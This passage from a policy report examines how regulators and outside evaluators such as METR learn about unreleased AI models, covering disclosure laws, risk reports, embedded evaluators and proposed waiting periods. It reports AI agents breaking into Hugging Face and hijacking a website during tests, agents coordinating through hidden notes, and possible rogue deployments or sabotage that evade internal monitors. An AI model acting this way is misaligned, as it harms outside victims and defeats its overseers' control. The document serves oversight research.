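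The RAISE Act would probably not have changed the outcome even if it had been in force. It defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so its shorter deadline would not have helped if the break-in fell outside that definition.

California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal people's data, but KQED found no law in force that required an AI developer to tell the public when its model had done the hacking. OpenAI and the other companies disclosed such incidents voluntarily and may not have disclosed all of them. Mission Local cited a later Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

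California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in defending his record. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but after the break-in they called for a stronger SB 53.

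General criminal law, including the ban on breaking into computers, applies whether or not the software involved has been released to the public. Trump's June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI for hacking. But the main American hacking law mostly punishes intentional access. OpenAI had told its models to hack within a test but had not told them to attack another company, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove intent.

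### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies in public but said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

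*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

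Lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority point out that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act exempts. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model reaches the market or goes into service, so it is a weak defence for tests of a model that Europeans could already use, but a much stronger one for tests of OpenAI's unreleased model. Since OpenAI tested released and unreleased models together, or at least models close to release, the Commission may have to work out what each model did and whether it was on the European market at the time.

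The limit on testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its models to stay inside one. The promise in the Code of Practice to assess risks throughout a model's life is more useful, but Kwon and Casper note that the code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so it can't bring an exempt model back under the law.

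Location could matter too, because the rule about a system "for own use" concerns systems that a company puts into service in the EU, and an American developer can run its internal models elsewhere. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected any EU organisations, but a European victim would not by itself mean that an unreleased model had been placed on the European market.

If the lawyers are right, developers have a reason to describe internal use as testing for as long as they can. If the Commission is right, a safety test could expose a company to a large fine, which might make developers contain their tests better but might also discourage them from testing dangerous abilities at all. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which regulators also want to know.

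### The case for waiting until release

Requiring paperwork for every experiment would make research slower and more expensive. AI companies train many versions of a model and discard most of them, so an official might end up reading a report on a version that no longer exists. This may be why federal officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. Kwon and Casper agree that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

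Information about how a developer trains and tests its best model would also be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and each office that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. SB 53 tries to reduce this risk by keeping the summaries confidential and letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but this means the public can't tell whether the system works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

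Public use also leads companies to correct mistakes, as it did with Bing's long conversations and Google's advice about glue on pizza. A model that only employees use gets less criticism, and its critics depend on the company for their pay. Heavy duties at release could therefore backfire if companies respond by keeping more models internal, where fewer people would find the faults.

These are good arguments for keeping duties light before release and for not treating every experiment as a product. They are much weaker as a defence of a company's silence after its model has broken into someone else's computers. Release was supposed to mark the point at which a model could harm outsiders, but this model has already harmed one. A confidential report to a regulator would be a small burden on the company and need not reveal how it trained the model.

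## How can outsiders learn about unreleased systems?

Accident reports reach officials only after a model has done harm. To learn about unreleased models earlier, outsiders rely mostly on what AI companies publish and on a few assessors to whom the companies have given access.

### What companies publish

A system card is usually published with the model it describes, so it rarely gives early warning that the model exists. It can also leave out important evidence. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's gains came from human researchers, not AI help, and that it had confirmed this by interviewing those involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic calling this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

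Anthropic published a staff survey suggesting that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that readers did not know how Anthropic had worded the question or how long people had spent answering it.

A risk report covers the danger from a company's AI as a whole, so a company can publish one even when no release is due. Anthropic's second, from August 14, 2026, was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which affected its rating for chemical and biological misuse.

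The August report covered events only up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

A reader also has to trust the company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. In March, METR (2026) had also read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and commented on what Anthropic had cut from the public version. The public can learn from such reviews whether something important is missing, but not what it is.

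Companies also publish results from models nobody else can use, such as the 2025 Olympiad score and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported in November 2026. A correct proof shows that a system can do at least that much, but the company decides which results to announce and usually leaves out the failures. A company that announces five solved problems may have tried ten or a thousand, a success rate of 50 percent or 0.5 percent.

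### Four companies in one month

METR's pilot assessment of early 2026 went further by giving outsiders access to the models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the AI was improving.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers February 16 to March 16. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was coming. A regular schedule suits risks from internal use, because a company can give its agents new abilities and permissions without releasing anything. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview during the period the report covers, weeks before the public heard of it.

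METR examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

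METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company then chose which private information METR could publish. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

Companies could also leave the pilot at any point before approving their information, and METR had agreed not to disclose that they had left. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether any others dropped out.

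METR was frank about how much it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That fairly describes the pilot, although METR stands by its conclusions.

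Periodic reviews can also miss what happens between them. METR tentatively planned its next review for late 2026. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in early May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so the whole episode fell between reviews.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies long term could close that gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not its competitors followed.

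By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for a month. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

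METR's access was broad but narrower than an employee's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team shared this view. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's results varied with how it analysed the data.

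| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative analyses in the third row fitted the data about equally well, so their wider range is a better guide to what the index can show. News summaries were less careful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, though METR said the link between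 benchmark scores and broader ability was uncertain.

Unreleased models made an important difference to the estimate. METR could date each one from the day it became available to most employees and place it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. With the internal models added, a lasting acceleration fits better. An outsider who knew everything about every product on sale could therefore have misjudged the pace of progress.

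METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

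If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress is the combined result of more computing power and better methods. Suppose computing power supplied a share *s* of the old rate of progress and still grows as fast as before. To double the total, better methods must then arrive faster by a factor of

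(2 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

This is 2.5 if *s* is one third and 3 if it is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests the required speedup may be about ten times by now, because the easiest improvements get used up first.

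In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak support. Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model of research, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's 2025 trial had already shown how unreliable people's impressions of their own speed can be.

### What METR could not publish

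METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including its estimates of how quickly training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra, Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup.

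Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since OpenAI would benefit from knowing what makes Anthropic's research faster. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," in METR's words. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Another reason to want the evidence is that the headline result suited Amodei, who had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up AI research.

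METR's access was most valuable where it could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

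The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Readers of the public report had waited almost twelve weeks for the correction and got it only because Anthropic had let METR see the private version.

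Outsiders have done less embedded work elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### From invitations to duties

In 2025, before any of these assessments, Stix and colleagues recommended in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies extend their safety policies to models they use only internally. Companies would test these models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't share, and set rules for who may use them and for what. An oversight board inside each company would review important decisions. These measures would improve how a company supervises itself. Outsiders would learn something only from the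 last recommendation, that companies share selected information with the government and plan with it for emergencies.

Amodei's second essay, from November 30, goes further by proposing a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
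- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

The first element would most affect what officials know, because companies' duties would start when they begin using a system internally. Anthropic would have had to assess Mythos Preview's risks in February, when its staff began using it. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's highest safety standards "woefully inadequate".

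Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regular public risk reports and independent evaluators. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends that companies disclose how far they have automated their own research. This overlaps with the information Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so lawmakers would have to decide whether companies should disclose it to the public or only to officials.

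Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's own wait could become longer.

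A two-week wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before staff used it. But the wait doesn't tell outsiders anything, and they can't see whether the company keeps to it. Safety and security researchers may use the model from the first day, and some of their work could also make models more capable. An evaluator would have to examine how the company divides its computing power between safety and security work and work on capabilities. METR had planned to do this at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

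Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since September, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. No American law requires such steps yet. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the redacted evidence without the company's consent.

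### Patel's 90 days in public

Patel likes Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to be able to use the model during that time. Under this rule, no model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. A company could still keep some models unreleased and take as long as it needed to prepare safeguards.

In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public. Fable 5 came out on June 9, so the 90 days would have ended on September 7, more than six months after staff began using Mythos Preview. A 14-day wait would have ended in March.

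Patel supports the rule mainly because a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to build the next one. A rogue agent in the company's data centre could corrupt the training of future models or leave them a way out of their test environments. Patel also expects the rule to help companies find and correct misbehaviour, alert the public and governments to progress, keep the leading company from becoming too powerful, and make the race between companies less intense.

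This argument is strong when a company doubts that it can control a model, but weaker when the problem is misuse, because a company can choose its staff but not its customers. A model that does whatever its user wants could be reasonably safe with trusted researchers but very dangerous with someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic paused general releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, which doesn't imply that its staff have trouble controlling its models.

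Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user building a weapon are also too weak to catch agents sabotaging the company. That holds if the same monitor does both jobs. But a filter that screens for dangerous chemistry is little help in finding hidden flaws in code, so solving one problem may not solve the other.

The rule could even increase misuse. A company that delays a release now loses sales but can continue its research. Under Patel's rule it would also lose its best research tool, which would give it a strong reason to release the model before the safeguards were ready. Someone outside the company would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

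Customers don't receive a released model's weights, but a company serving millions of people usually has to run copies in more data centres, some owned by partners. This gives thieves more targets than if the model were kept in one restricted cluster. Competitors can also copy some of a public model's abilities more cheaply by training their own models on its answers.

Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, to limit how much it helps foreign rivals. Competitors could still learn from its other answers, and a US law would not make Chinese companies wait. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if research stopped completely. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could keep using their older models.

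Public use is also a limited test of the danger Patel worries about most. If the public version refuses AI research, users will never see how it behaves while doing that work. Most of them will ask everyday questions, and few can afford to run hundreds of agents at once, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as outsiders do. This is a rough guess, but even a much smaller difference would leave many kinds of failure undiscovered.

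Unlike METR's visits, release would still let independent researchers such as Epoch AI test a model on their own tasks without asking permission, and the company couldn't redact the results. Patel's rule would therefore do more to inform people about what AI can do than to prove that a model is safe enough to build its successor.

### What each method would catch

| Method | What it reveals | Who sees it | Who can withhold it |
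| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System cards and risk reports | Test results and the company's own view of the risk | Everyone | The company, within limits set by law |
| Published results from unreleased models | A minimum level of ability in one field | Everyone | The company |
| METR's four-company pilot | What internal agents could do at one time | METR; the public gets a summary | Each company, which could also leave silently |
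| METR's work at Anthropic | The pace of progress and its likely causes | METR; the public gets the conclusions | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risks from the start of training or internal use | Evaluators and officials; the public in part | Depends on the final text |
| Patel's rule | How a filtered version behaves in public | Everyone | The company, if it never uses the model for AI research |

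For officials who don't know that a model exists, the most useful change would be to require developers to assess and report each frontier model when they start using it internally. California's confidential summaries are the closest thing to this now. To learn about a sudden change, such as agents starting to coordinate in May, outsiders need an evaluator who is there when it happens and free to report it.

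The speed of research is harder to observe. Measuring it requires the dates and scores of internal models over a year or more. METR had this data at Anthropic and has not published it for any other company. Public release is the best way to find the odd failures that appear when millions of people use a product, but it would reveal little about how a company's agents behave in its own data centre.

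State and European laws already require some of the documents companies publish, but METR's assessments, the 14-day wait and Anthropic's embedded evaluators all depend on the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Any of the four companies in its pilot can refuse to take part in the next one.
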